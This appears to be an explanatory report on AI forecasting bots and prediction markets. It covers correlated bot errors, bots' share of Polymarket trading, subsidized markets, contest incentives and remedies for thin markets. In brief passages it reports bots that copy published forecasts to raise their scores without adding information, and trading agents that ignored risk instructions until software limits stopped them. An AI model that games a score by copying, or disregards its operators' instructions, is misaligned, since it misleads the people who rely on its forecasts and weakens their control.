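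### How many forecasters a group of bots is worth

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, trade against an LMSR with b at 100. Each run had 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The copies traded in turn for three rounds. Each copy saw the current price and bet when its stated confidence exceeded it.

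The copies were all right or all wrong far more often than independent traders would have been. The correlation between their errors was 0.70, so by the effective-number formula ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, while one copy working alone managed 70.2%. Markets with anywhere from five to 40 copies did about equally well. Varying the bots helped somewhat:

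| Bots in the group | Correlation of errors | Independent forecasters, ten bots | Limit for any number of bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| One model playing ten roles, such as sceptic and domain expert | 0.44 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Models from different families | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

Part of the similarity comes from preference optimization, a late stage of training that teaches a model to give the kind of answer people prefer. In the larger version of Tulu 3, an open model, this step raised the correlation between copies' errors from 0.47 to 0.75 and their accuracy from 68% to 78%.

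The exact figures may not carry over to forecasting, because the models were small and questions about misconceptions may mislead many models at once. But bots that forecast real events behave similarly. Metaculus found that its spring 2026 bot team gained little from growing beyond two members and got worse beyond ten, partly because the larger teams included weaker bots. Metaculus also reported that the ten highest-placed bot makers who answered its survey all used a recent GPT-5 model in their final forecasts.

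Such bots can make a group's combined forecast less accurate. For example, ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.7 independent forecasters. The table shows how many independent forecasters a simple average is worth after forty copies of one bot join, if each copy is as accurate as a typical person and the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.7.

| Treatment of the 40 bots | Bots' errors correlate with people's at 0.3 | Bots' errors correlate with people's at 0.1 |
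|---|---|---|
| Left out | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Each counts as one member | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Their average counts as one member | 2.8 | 3.0 |

If every bot counts as a member, the group does worse than it would without bots, because the bots' shared mistakes outweigh the people's forecasts. How much the bots can add depends on how closely their errors resemble the people's. Begin and colleagues had no human forecasters to compare with, so an operator has to estimate the resemblance from past questions that both people and bots answered.

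### Averaging models that differ

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probabilities on 208 settled Manifold questions. The models ranged from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and none could search the web. Their averaged forecast had a Brier score of 0.266, about twice the market's 0.132 in August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended.

That comparison is imperfect because about three-quarters of the questions had settled by August 2025. For those questions, the market's score comes from its closing price, and some models may have remembered the answers. A cleaner comparison uses the four models whose training data ended in September 2024, before most of the questions settled. Each model's Brier score was 1.6 to 1.9 times that of the market's September 2024 price.

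On 94 questions that settled after every model's training data ended, the average forecast of all 15 models scored 0.313, worse than always answering 50%. Douven used older questions to fit a weight for each model, and the weighted forecast scored 0.241 on the same 94 questions. A model's weight depended more on how independent its errors were than on how accurate it was. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher probability from one of those models lowered the combined forecast.

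This modestly supports choosing bots that make unusual mistakes. The weighted forecast beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from avoiding some very bad forecasts. A score of 0.241 is also barely better than guessing, though models with access to search would presumably do better.

### Whether AI agents can pool what they separately know

A good market also combines facts that different traders hold. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested this in 4,076 LMSR markets with three AI traders each. The traders bet on whether a company would meet a profit target, which depended on whether sales had been good in three countries. Each trader privately learned the result for one or two countries, and together they always knew enough to determine the answer.

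In the easiest version, the company met its target if at least two countries had done well. A trader who knows that country A did well puts the chance at 75% and moves the price there. The next trader works out that A did well, because the price would otherwise be 25%. If that trader knows that B also did well, the price should go to 100%.

In the hardest version, each trader knew two countries' results, and the company met its target only if exactly two countries had done well. All three had done well, so the price should have fallen to zero. The third trader could work this out only by noticing that the second had left the price at 50%, because if country C had done badly, the second trader would have known the answer and moved the price.

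| Version | Each trader knows | Target met if | Median price of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One country | At least two did well | Almost $1 |
| Medium | One country | All three did well (one did not) | Almost $1 |
| Hard | One country | All three did well (they did) | 73¢ |
| Very hard | Two countries | Exactly two did well (all three did) | 50¢ |

Allowing public comments, adding rounds of trading and telling the agents what had worked in earlier markets made no clear difference. In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 of the markets with stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They found the right answer more often in the three easier versions. In the hardest version, they stayed near 50% where weaker models had often been confidently wrong.

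People also struggle with such reasoning. Galanis cites an analysis of 664 experimental markets with human traders, in which prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the traders' private information.

On AI questions, bots can therefore probably combine simple clues, such as a job advertisement found by one bot and a leaked model name found by another. They are more likely to miss clues from inaction, such as a usually well-informed trader not selling. But they can only combine clues if they have different ones. Galanis gave each agent its own information, whereas bots that run similar searches mostly read the same articles.

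### Bots that repeat the published forecast

When Metaculus began its bot tournaments, it warned that a bot would do extremely well just by copying the community prediction or another site's forecast, even if it couldn't reason. Copying would improve the bot's score but add no information to the forecast it copied.

Imagine a tournament that publishes the median forecast and includes bots in it. Five people forecast 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 70%, so the median is 40%. Ten bots then copy that figure. The median doesn't change, but the question now appears to have 15 forecasters, most of whom agree exactly. Then a laboratory publishes documentation for its next model, and all five people raise their forecasts to 80%. The median stays at 40% because the ten bots outnumber them. If the bots copy the published figure again, they resubmit 40%, so the median won't move however strong the news is. Giving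 recent forecasts more weight doesn't help if the bots resubmit every day.

In a market, a bot whose forecast matches the current price has no reason to bet, so copying does less direct harm. The harm comes when someone averages forecasts from several sites and bots on one of them copy another.

An operator who can run the bot can measure how much it copies:

1. Run the bot on a set of open questions as usual, with the market price or community prediction in view.
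2. At the same moment, run it again after removing that figure, and any mention of it in search results.
3. Calculate how far the bot moves towards the price when it can see it. If the price is 40%, and the bot says 50% without seeing it and 42% after seeing it, the bot has closed eight of the ten points, or 80% of the gap.
4. In a private trial, show the bot a false price. If it says 58% when shown 60%, a 20-point change in the price has moved its forecast by 16 points, which confirms the 80%.
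5. Once the questions settle, check whether averaging the price with the bot's blind forecasts gives a better Brier score than the price alone.

The first four steps don't depend on outcomes, so an operator can finish them in a day. They are also a better test than looking for bots that agree with the price, since an accurate bot will often agree with an accurate price.

If a bot belongs to a member, the operator can compare the forecasts it makes before and after the platform reveals the community prediction. To prevent copying, Metaculus asked bots the questions from one of its human contests before revealing the community prediction. A bot can still copy Polymarket's price if the same question is listed there.

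Bot makers can also unintentionally train bots to imitate the crowd. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, describes instructions that Metaculus had tuned to bring a bot's forecasts close to the community prediction. The tuned bot did better than the original by that measure but scored worse in a live tournament, averaging 2.76 points per question against the original's 4.71.

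### Whether platforms count bots

As of October 2025, Metaculus left bots out of its combined forecasts by default, though that may have changed since. When it makes an exception and counts them, the question's sidebar shows the words "Include Bots". In September, lsabor (2025), a contributor to Metaculus's public code, proposed counting bots by default on all new questions. Others suggested waiting until January and moved the discussion to a private channel. It is therefore worth checking the sidebar before quoting a Metaculus forecast.

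Metaculus (2026) doesn't let bots win prizes in the Metaculus Cup. In the separate bot tournaments, each user can have only one bot that is eligible to win money, and Metaculus may inspect its code. This discourages one person from entering 40 copies of a bot, but many people can still build bots on the same model.

Polymarket and Kalshi prices have no such filter. A bot's order moves the price as much as a person's order of the same size, so the more bots trade, the more they influence the forecast.

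### Why an accurate bot can lose money trading

A bot can be nearly as accurate as the market and still lose money, because it bets only where it disagrees with the price, and those may be the cases where it is wrong. Suppose 100 contracts all trade around 50 cents. The bot agrees with the price on 80 of them and estimates 65% on the other 20, where the true chance is 52%. Its expected Brier score across all 100 is 0.253, against 0.250 for the price, so the two look about equally accurate. The bot buys those 20 contracts at an asking price of 51.5 cents.

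Kalshi charges a fee of 7% × price × (1 − price) for accepting a waiting offer, according to the trading instructions in *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026). At 51.5 cents the fee is about 1.75 cents, so the bot pays about 53.25 cents for a contract worth 52.

Betting too much makes the loss worse. The Kelly criterion, a standard rule for sizing bets, gives the share of one's money to stake as (p − q)/(1 − q), where p is the estimated probability and q is the price. With its estimate of 65%, the bot would stake 28% of its money on each contract. At the true chance of 52%, the right stake is 1%, even before fees.

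*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 58 Polymarket trades that an AI agent had proposed, using the same forecasts with different betting rules. Betting $10 on each trade lost 10.7%, while betting more when the agent's forecast was further from the price lost 55.5%. A rule that filtered out doubtful trades, capped the total at risk and bet a quarter of the Kelly amount made 15.9%. That profit was only $131 from 42 trades, so it could easily be luck. The forecasts were also poor (Brier score 0.329), so the replay is better evidence about bet sizes than about accurate bots.

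Wang and colleagues also summarize two larger tests. In Prophet Arena, leading models were about as accurate as market prices but didn't break even. In Prediction Arena, six models each traded $10,000 on Kalshi for 57 days, and all six lost between 16% and 31%. The models often ignored written advice about risk, and only limits built into the software constrained them.

An operator therefore shouldn't judge a bot's forecasts by its trading profit, or expect an accurate bot to keep trading without a subsidy.

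### How much of Polymarket is automated

The best-documented count of bots is *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), by the blockchain data company Bitquery. It covers 1.65 billion trades between September 2025 and August 2026. Bitquery classed a wallet as machine-run if it placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders that month. Of 2.3 million wallets, 12,685 (0.5%) met both conditions, and they placed 63% of the trades and accounted for 28% of the money.

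Those figures are minimums because the test misses bots that trade only a few times a day. Under a looser version, based on when trades were filled, bots accounted for 44% of the money. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* reports a Bloomberg estimate that bots made up 5% of wallets and 75% of volume, but doesn't explain how Bloomberg identified them. Outsiders can't run Bitquery's test on Kalshi because its trades are anonymous.

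The machines concentrate on markets that settle quickly:

| Time left before settlement | Machine-run wallets' share of money traded |
|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 55% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 31% |
| An hour to a day | 26% |
| A day to a week | 19% |
| More than a week | 16% |

Many AI questions stay open for months, so these bots probably do only a small part of the trading for most of that time. Bitquery doesn't give a separate figure for AI questions. Its test also misses the kind of bot that could replace a skilled analyst, because such a bot might research a question once a day and place one order.

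### What trading bots do to prices and people

Bots can make related prices consistent. Suppose Yes and No on a model release by March each cost 50 cents, while Yes on a release by June costs 45. Buying No for March and Yes for June costs 95 cents and pays at least $1 whatever happens. DL News reported in August 2025 that traders had made almost $40 million on Polymarket in a year from this kind of riskless trade, known as arbitrage, and that some of the largest of these traders behaved like bots. Such trades remove contradictions between prices, but the trader doesn't need a view on when the release will come.

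Galanis reviews studies of stock markets which found that automated trading generally made it easier to trade and helped prices absorb information. But Galanis also cites a 2018 study by Weller, which found that automated trading can reduce how much research traders do, so that prices contain less information about companies.

The same could happen on an AI question. An analyst spends $60 on research and concludes that a contract priced at 60 cents is worth 70. If the analyst can buy 1,000 contracts at an average of 62 cents, the expected profit before research costs is $80. But if a bot spots the buying after 200 contracts at 61 cents and pushes the price to 67, the remaining 800 contracts earn only 3 cents each. The total falls to $42, which doesn't cover the research. The price improves faster, but the analyst has no reason to research the next question.

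Slower people can also lose money by leaving offers in the order book. If someone offers to sell Yes at 42 cents and the laboratory announces the release, a bot can buy before the seller reads the news, and the seller loses 58 cents per contract. People who expect this will stop posting offers, and the spread will widen unless bots post their own.

Bitquery's profit figures don't show bots taking money from people overall. They cover markets that opened and settled between 11 and 19 August 2026:

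| | Wallets | Result before fees | Fees | Result after fees | Finished ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-run | 3,362 | −$0.47 million | $2.35 million | −$2.82 million | 34.4% |
| Everyone else | 84,417 | +$0.77 million | $4.63 million | −$3.86 million | 37.8% |

The people, together with any bots that the test missed, were slightly ahead before fees and lost money only because of them. The data cover only nine days of short-lived markets, and the result conflicts with Della Vedova's much larger sample, in which automated traders came out ahead of casual users. An average over all bots also hides the few that win consistently.

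### Whether bots replace informed traders or drive out the rest

Bots can take over some of the work of traders who leave, such as keeping related prices consistent and reacting to announcements. Even bots that lose money can help, since informed people can profit from their mistakes, as they do from those of other noise traders. But if many bots make the same mistake, only an informed trader with enough money can correct the price.

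Some evidence suggests that people are leaving. Bitquery found that fewer than 4% of the wallets that arrived in February 2026 were still trading six months later. The share of money in trades with a machine on at least one side rose from about a quarter to 49% in a year. In Kiplinger's *Why You Should Avoid Prediction Markets*, Stephen Harbeck advises ordinary people to stop betting because their opponents have AI tools and possibly inside information. Such warnings could drive people away whether or not bots are the main reason they lose.

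None of this shows that bots caused the departures. Many casual users would have left anyway, and fees may have driven out others. Pew Research Center found that the typical Polymarket user placed 46 trades over six weeks in May and June 2026, averaging $6.50 each, so many may have been trading for fun. Total daily users had also tripled by spring 2026, when bots were already growing.

The evidence that bots can't replace people with special knowledge is stronger. The simple bots that Tao and colleagues tested added nothing measurable to market prices, and the copies in Begin's experiment failed together. On AI questions months from settlement, bots do too little of the trading for either effect to be large yet. The bigger risk is that bots discourage the analysts whose research moves prices, as Weller's result suggests.

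Polymarket's public record allows a more direct test. A researcher could take accounts that opened in the same week and traded the same kind of question, with similar times to settlement. They could then compare how many were still trading three months later among those that had traded mostly against bots and those that had traded mostly against people. The researcher should separate out accounts that had regularly beaten the prices they paid, because their departure matters most.

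## Restoring accuracy after skilled forecasters have gone

A platform that has lost its skilled forecasters can often buy the same work from someone else. It can add money to the market to reward whoever corrects the price, or it can pay people directly. If neither works, the platform has to make better use of the forecasts it still receives.

### Subsidizing the market

In a market that uses the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), the sponsor's money goes to people who improve the forecast. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) shows that a trader who raises the probability of the actual outcome from p to p′ earns b × ln(p′/p), where b is an amount the sponsor sets. The payments for successive moves add up to the payment for the whole move, and no price can pass 100%. A sponsor who opens a yes/no question at 50% can therefore lose at most b × ln 2,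 which is $69 if b is $100 and $6,931 if b is $10,000.

Someone deciding whether to do the research needs to know the expected reward. If the price is p and the true chance turns out to be q, moving the price to q earns on average

b × [q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

*Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (Dudík, Frongillo and Vaughan, 2014) treats this amount as the belief's value to the market maker. The table assumes that the price starts at 50%.

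| True chance found by research | Reward, b = $100 | Reward, b = $10,000 | b that repays $60 of research | Sponsor's maximum loss at that b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $2 | $201 | $2,980 | $2,065 |
| 70% | $8 | $823 | $729 | $505 |
| 90% | $37 | $3,681 | $163 | $113 |
| 100% | $69 | $6,931 | $87 | $60 |

The sponsor usually pays less than the maximum. If b is $729 and trading stops at 70%, the sponsor loses $245 if the event happens and gains $372 if it doesn't. The sponsor's average cost is $60, the same amount the researcher earns.

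Trading often continues after the result is public, and then most of the subsidy can go to whoever reads the news fastest. Suppose the market maker's depth, b, is $10,000, and a researcher who moves the price from 50% to a correct 70% expects to earn $823. The first person to trade on the result then earns $6,109 on average. To reduce this waste, Dudík and colleagues propose lowering the depth as the information becomes less useful, without changing the current price. If b falls to $1,000 before the news, the fast trader expects only $611, while the researcher still expects $823.

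Rewards that shrink over time also encourage people to trade early. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) shows that proper scoring rules can still lead people to withhold information or mislead others, and recommends discounting rewards over time. The sponsor can plan the discount in advance, because *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu, 2026) shows how to adjust depth to spread the expected loss over a market's life. But nobody outside a laboratory knows when it will announce a model, so b has to fall steadily, which also reduces the reward for late research. Cancelling all trades made after the announcement would avoid this, if the rules clearly define when the announcement happens.

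A large subsidy also requires traders with enough money to move the price. With the liquidity parameter b at $10,000, moving the price from 50% to 70% costs $5,108, and a trader with $100 can move it only half a percentage point. With b at $100, the same $100 moves it from 50% to 82%. *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues, 2017) analyses a similar trade-off, in which the market maker's settings either bias the price or slow its convergence. If the likely participants can each risk about $500, a b of $1,000 lets one of them move the price from 50% to about 70%.

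The b × ln 2 limit applies only when a market has two outcomes that each start at 50%. If the sponsor opens a market at 10% and the event happens, the loss can reach 2.3 × b. A question about which of eight laboratories will lead a leaderboard can cost the sponsor 2.1 × b.

### Subsidies compared with noise traders' losses

In the earlier example of Kyle's model, noise traders lost about $217 on average, enough to pay three informed traders $72 each. A sponsor who set b at about $312 would risk losing the same amount. Noise traders cost the platform nothing, but they choose which questions to bet on, and few choose obscure benchmarks. A sponsor can pick the question, but everyone else can read the resulting forecast for free, so a useful question may still have no sponsor.

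Noise traders' losses may also go to market makers instead of researchers. *Who Aggregates Information?* (Zang, Andrade and Nakajima, 2026) models an order book operating beside a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). In the model, market makers on the order book quote outside the range to which news could move the price, so informed traders go to the LMSR. The market makers profit from enthusiasts who overpay. In one day of Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, persistent market makers made 91.4% of their profit at settlement, which fits this account. But Polymarket had no LMSR beside those contracts, so nobody has tested whether informed traders would move to one.

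Prediction markets, including Polymarket, have generally replaced automated market makers with order books once trading volume grew (*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, 2026). A subsidized logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which is a type of automated market maker, is therefore most useful on a question with too little trading to support an order book.

### Paying forecasters directly

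An operator who knows whom to hire can pay them a flat fee. Paying three forecasters $60 each per question would cost $3,600 for 20 questions. But a flat fee doesn't reward extra effort, and it can't attract anyone the operator hasn't heard of, such as someone who has found errors in a benchmark's answer key.

Prizes can attract such people. Metaculus offers bot makers $175,000 a year, according to its *FutureEval* (2026). Its main contest pays $50,000 for 300 to 500 questions, or $100 to $167 a question, shared among the winners.

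But a prize for the best score encourages people to exaggerate. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who put an event's chance at 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

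Real contestants make this calculation. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, said he modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that the distortion is greater when there are fewer questions, and that a title such as "superforecaster" can have the same effect as a cash prize. A single large prize would therefore be a poor choice for a contest on ten AI questions.

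Exaggeration doesn't always make the combined forecast worse. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. An operator can't rely on this improvement, because the exaggeration depends on what each contestant expects the others to do.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without chance can always make honesty the best strategy. They propose a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With two forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

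½ + ½ × (rival's squared error − own squared error)

In the example, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80% and 49.4% if she reports 95%, so she does better by being honest. However, skill barely affects who wins. With many questions, the organizer can hold a lottery on each and give the prize to whoever wins most often. But with two forecasters, one whose Brier score is better by 0.02 would need about 1,800 questions to have an 80% chance of the prize. The method also assumes that forecasters can't learn anything about one question from the answer to another, which is often false for AI benchmarks.

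Paying every forecaster according to their Brier score avoids both problems but costs more. Changing a forecast from 50% to a correct 70% improves the expected score by 0.04. To repay $60 of research, the operator would have to pay $60 for each improvement of 0.04, so a perfect forecast would earn $375 more than a guess of 50%. The operator would have to pay every forecaster who found the answer, while an LMSR pays for it once. In return, the operator would get several independent forecasts.

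### Paying interest on long-dated contracts

Prizes and subsidies are a poor remedy when people stay away because a contract ties up their money for years, but paying interest on their positions can help. In the earlier example, a trader who gave artificial general intelligence a 5% chance within five years, and could earn 4% on savings, would bet against it only if Yes cost more than 22 cents. If the exchange paid 3.25% a year on the position, Kalshi's rate in early 2026, the threshold would fall to about 9 cents, assuming a steady price.

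Interest at that rate has much less effect on someone who expects to earn 10% a year from shares. If we ignore risk, it would lower their threshold only from 41 cents to 33.

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) tested the idea in 400 simulated markets. Each had ten traders run by the language model GPT-5.2, with $10,000 apiece. The true chance of the event was 5% or 95%, and each trader saw 200 random draws that gave evidence about that chance. They traded for ten rounds and could put any remaining cash into a safe investment or a risky one. The contracts settled in either four days or two years, and positions either earned interest or did not.

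| Time to settlement | Interest | Average error of final price | Share of wealth in the market | Final spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | No | 2.0 points | 75% | 1.3¢ |
| 2 years | No | 2.8 points | 17% | 2.7¢ |
| 4 days | Yes | 2.0 points | 74% | 1.1¢ |
| 2 years | Yes | 2.1 points | 62% | 2.3¢ |

The longer wait added 0.72 points to the error without interest but only 0.12 points with it, so interest removed about 83% of the increase. Given the standard error, however, interest could have removed anywhere from about an eighth of the increase to all of it. The improvement was not statistically significant for prices averaged over all ten rounds.

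The experiment is good evidence that interest draws money into long-dated markets when traders weigh it against other investments, but weaker evidence about how human traders would respond. Maresca removed cautious traders after trial runs in which they rarely traded, which probably raised participation. The traders were also given their information, so the experiment can't show whether interest would persuade anyone to study an AI question. The loss of accuracy to be repaired was also small. An earlier study of the Intrade exchange, which Maresca cites, found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 points in contracts more than 100 days from settlement, although distant events may simply be harder to price.

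Paying 4% interest on $100,000 of open positions costs an exchange $4,000 a year. The exchange can recover much of this by investing the traders' stakes in safe assets, so interest may be the cheapest remedy for a question about 2030. Interest won't bring back anyone who left because their employer banned them from taking part.

### Getting more from the remaining forecasts

Recombining existing forecasts costs almost nothing, but whoever combines them has to change the weights when skilled forecasters leave. Suppose a market's price is typically 10 points from the true chance, a tournament's forecast is typically 12 points off, and the two errors are unrelated. The most accurate weighted average gives the market 59% of the weight and is typically 7.7 points off. If skilled traders leave and the market's error doubles to 20 points, its best weight falls to 26%, and the average is typically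 10.3 points off. Keeping the old weights would raise that to 12.8 points, which is worse than using the tournament alone.

Since nobody observes the true chance, the operator has to estimate the weights from settled questions. *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (2025) describes a system that learns forecasters' weights from their past errors and lets them come and go. It mentions equal weights as a robust alternative, and they are a sensible choice when few questions have settled. Within a tournament, the operator can recalculate Budescu and Chen's contribution weights without the people who have left.

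Adding a bot's forecast sometimes helps. In *AIA Forecaster*, combining the bot's forecast with the market price, with about a third of the weight on the bot, beat either one alone in busy markets. But *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which compared how well people and models judged new ventures, found that combining the best human with the best model did worse than the model alone. An operator should therefore add a forecaster only if the combination has done better on past questions.

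Correcting prices for known biases is risky. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* measured the bias in six subjects, none of them AI, so applying one of its corrections to AI forecasts could move them in the wrong direction. The bias also changes over time. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, found that traders overpriced unlikely temperatures mainly far from settlement, and overpriced likely ones much more in the last 12 hours. Simple corrections produced no significant gain. A correction fitted before skilled traders left may be even less reliable, because those traders affected the size of the bias.

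### When to publish a range, or nothing

In January 2026, Kalshi's price for Donald Trump acquiring part of Greenland rose from 30% to 39% in two days on just $24,000 of Yes trades, and briefly reached 60%. According to Public Notice's *How Kalshi infects the news*, CNN's presenters quoted a 43% chance as a sign that people were putting money behind their views.

The blogger whirligigbear, in *Don't just put the chart on the screen*, advises journalists to report a market's volume and the money available within five cents of the midpoint, sampled every hour for a day. Repeated sampling matters because someone could post large orders just before a check and cancel them afterwards. An operator could turn this into three rules:

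- Publish a single number if there is money within five cents all day, the spread is no more than about three cents, and someone with a good record has traded since the last relevant news.
- Publish a range if the market fails one of these tests but still has current orders. The range should cover the bid, the ask and any independent forecast. With a bid of 34 cents, an ask of 43 and a tournament forecast of 52%, that gives 34% to 52%. The operator should explain that this is the spread of available estimates, and that the true chance may lie outside it.
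- Publish no price if there are no orders within five cents of the midpoint, or if the displayed price is a trade from before the latest news. Polymarket displays the last trade whenever the spread exceeds ten cents, so this can easily happen.

The thresholds are judgement calls, so the operator should announce them in advance. Otherwise it could withhold a forecast because the number is embarrassing.

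A simple base rate can replace a withheld market price. If a laboratory has released eight models in the past 24 months, and releases are equally likely at any time, the chance of at least one next month is 1 − e^(−8/24), or 28%. This estimate uses no current news, but nobody can manipulate it by trading.

### Asking laboratories to publish what they know

A larger subsidy can't lawfully bring back employees who stopped forecasting because of a duty of confidentiality. It only increases their temptation to break that duty. But a laboratory can publish some of what its employees know.

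A laboratory would reveal the least by giving a range of dates, for example by saying each month whether it expects to release a model that quarter. It could also publish the probability of a release, which outsiders could score like any other forecast. Benchmark maintainers could publish the errors they find in their answer keys, so that people don't have to infer them from market prices.

A laboratory could also run a market for its own staff and publish the price on a fixed schedule. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) lists Ford, Google, General Electric and Chevron among the companies that have used markets based on scoring rules. If the market forecasts a release date, the laboratory would have to exclude staff who can change that date, or use play money to reduce their incentive to change it.

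The weakness of all these options is that the laboratory decides what to reveal. It may announce an early date to worry rivals, or stop publishing when a project is late. A fixed schedule and a public record of past accuracy would make both easier to notice. A publicly traded laboratory would also need to release the information to everyone at once. Outsiders cannot force a laboratory to do any of this, so an operator should ask but plan for a refusal.

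Asking people close to a laboratory may not be an adequate substitute for a statement from the laboratory itself. Chen and colleagues found that, in Manifold's markets about personal goals, traders who had previously interacted with the person whose goal it was picked the winning side no more often than strangers did. Friends of a laboratory's staff may have better information than those traders had.

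### Whether AI traders make small subsidies enough

Cheap AI research could make small subsidized markets workable. If it costs $60 to find out that a 50% price should be 70%, the market needs a maximum subsidy of $505 for a trader to recover that cost. If a bot does the research for $8, the maximum subsidy falls to $67, and if the bot's cost fell to $1, about $8 would be enough. A market run by a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) also needs no human market maker, so with research at $1 per question, a sponsor with $1,000 could fund more than 100 such questions.

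The main objection is that the sponsor may not need a market. Bots built on the same model tend to share their mistakes, so the first one to trade would collect the reward and the others would add little. The sponsor could instead buy that bot's forecast for $8.

In Galanis and Mikhalishchev's model, traders who each have part of the relevant information can buy more before trading. As information gets cheaper, a market can switch abruptly from failing to combine the traders' knowledge to combining all of it, while a poll of the same traders improves only gradually. But the model assumes rational traders and unlimited rounds of trading. Its main guarantee also applies to contracts that pay a different amount in every possible situation, which excludes yes/no contracts because they pay the same $1 in many situations.

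Current AI traders are also poor at managing bets. When Arora and Malpani replayed four sets of Kalshi markets, a language-model agent traded aggressively and lost heavily at settlement, while an agent that traded at random lost less. In an LMSR, such losses would reduce the amount the sponsor pays, but the price would stay wrong unless someone better informed corrected it.

Paying for tighter spreads doesn't solve this. Dalen points out that automated quotes may narrow the spread before a scheduled announcement and still leave slower traders worse off when the news arrives. For now, a sponsor with many small questions and no private information to collect should buy forecasts from several different bots. A subsidized market makes more sense when different people are likely to know different facts.

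### Choosing a remedy for one forecast

Someone who faces a single AI forecast can read down this table and stop at the first row that applies.

| Situation | What to do | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Every plausible probability leads to the same decision | Use the forecast as it is | None |
| The price follows another market | Use the original and count the two as one forecast | The original may be thin too |
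| There are no orders within five cents, or no trades since the latest news | Ignore the price and use a base rate or a fresh forecast | A base rate misses current news |
| Many tournament forecasts predate the latest news | Recalculate the median from recent forecasts | May discard a specialist's view |
| The answer depends on a laboratory's confidential decision | Ask the laboratory for a range of dates, and forecast the quarter instead of the day | The laboratory may refuse or mislead |
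| The contract settles in more than a year and the price is below 10% or above 90% | Check whether the exchange pays interest, and compare with a tournament | The tournament's forecasts may be old |
| Bots do most of the trading | Get a forecast from a different model that can't see the price | About $8, and the models may share mistakes |
| Outsiders could find the answer but few are trying | Hire a forecaster with a good record, or sponsor an LMSR if there is no obvious candidate | About $60 for a forecaster; for an LMSR that repays the same research, up to $505 if the price is 20 points off |
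| Several traders with good records are still active | Use the midpoint and quote the spread | Prices on single companies may run a few points high |
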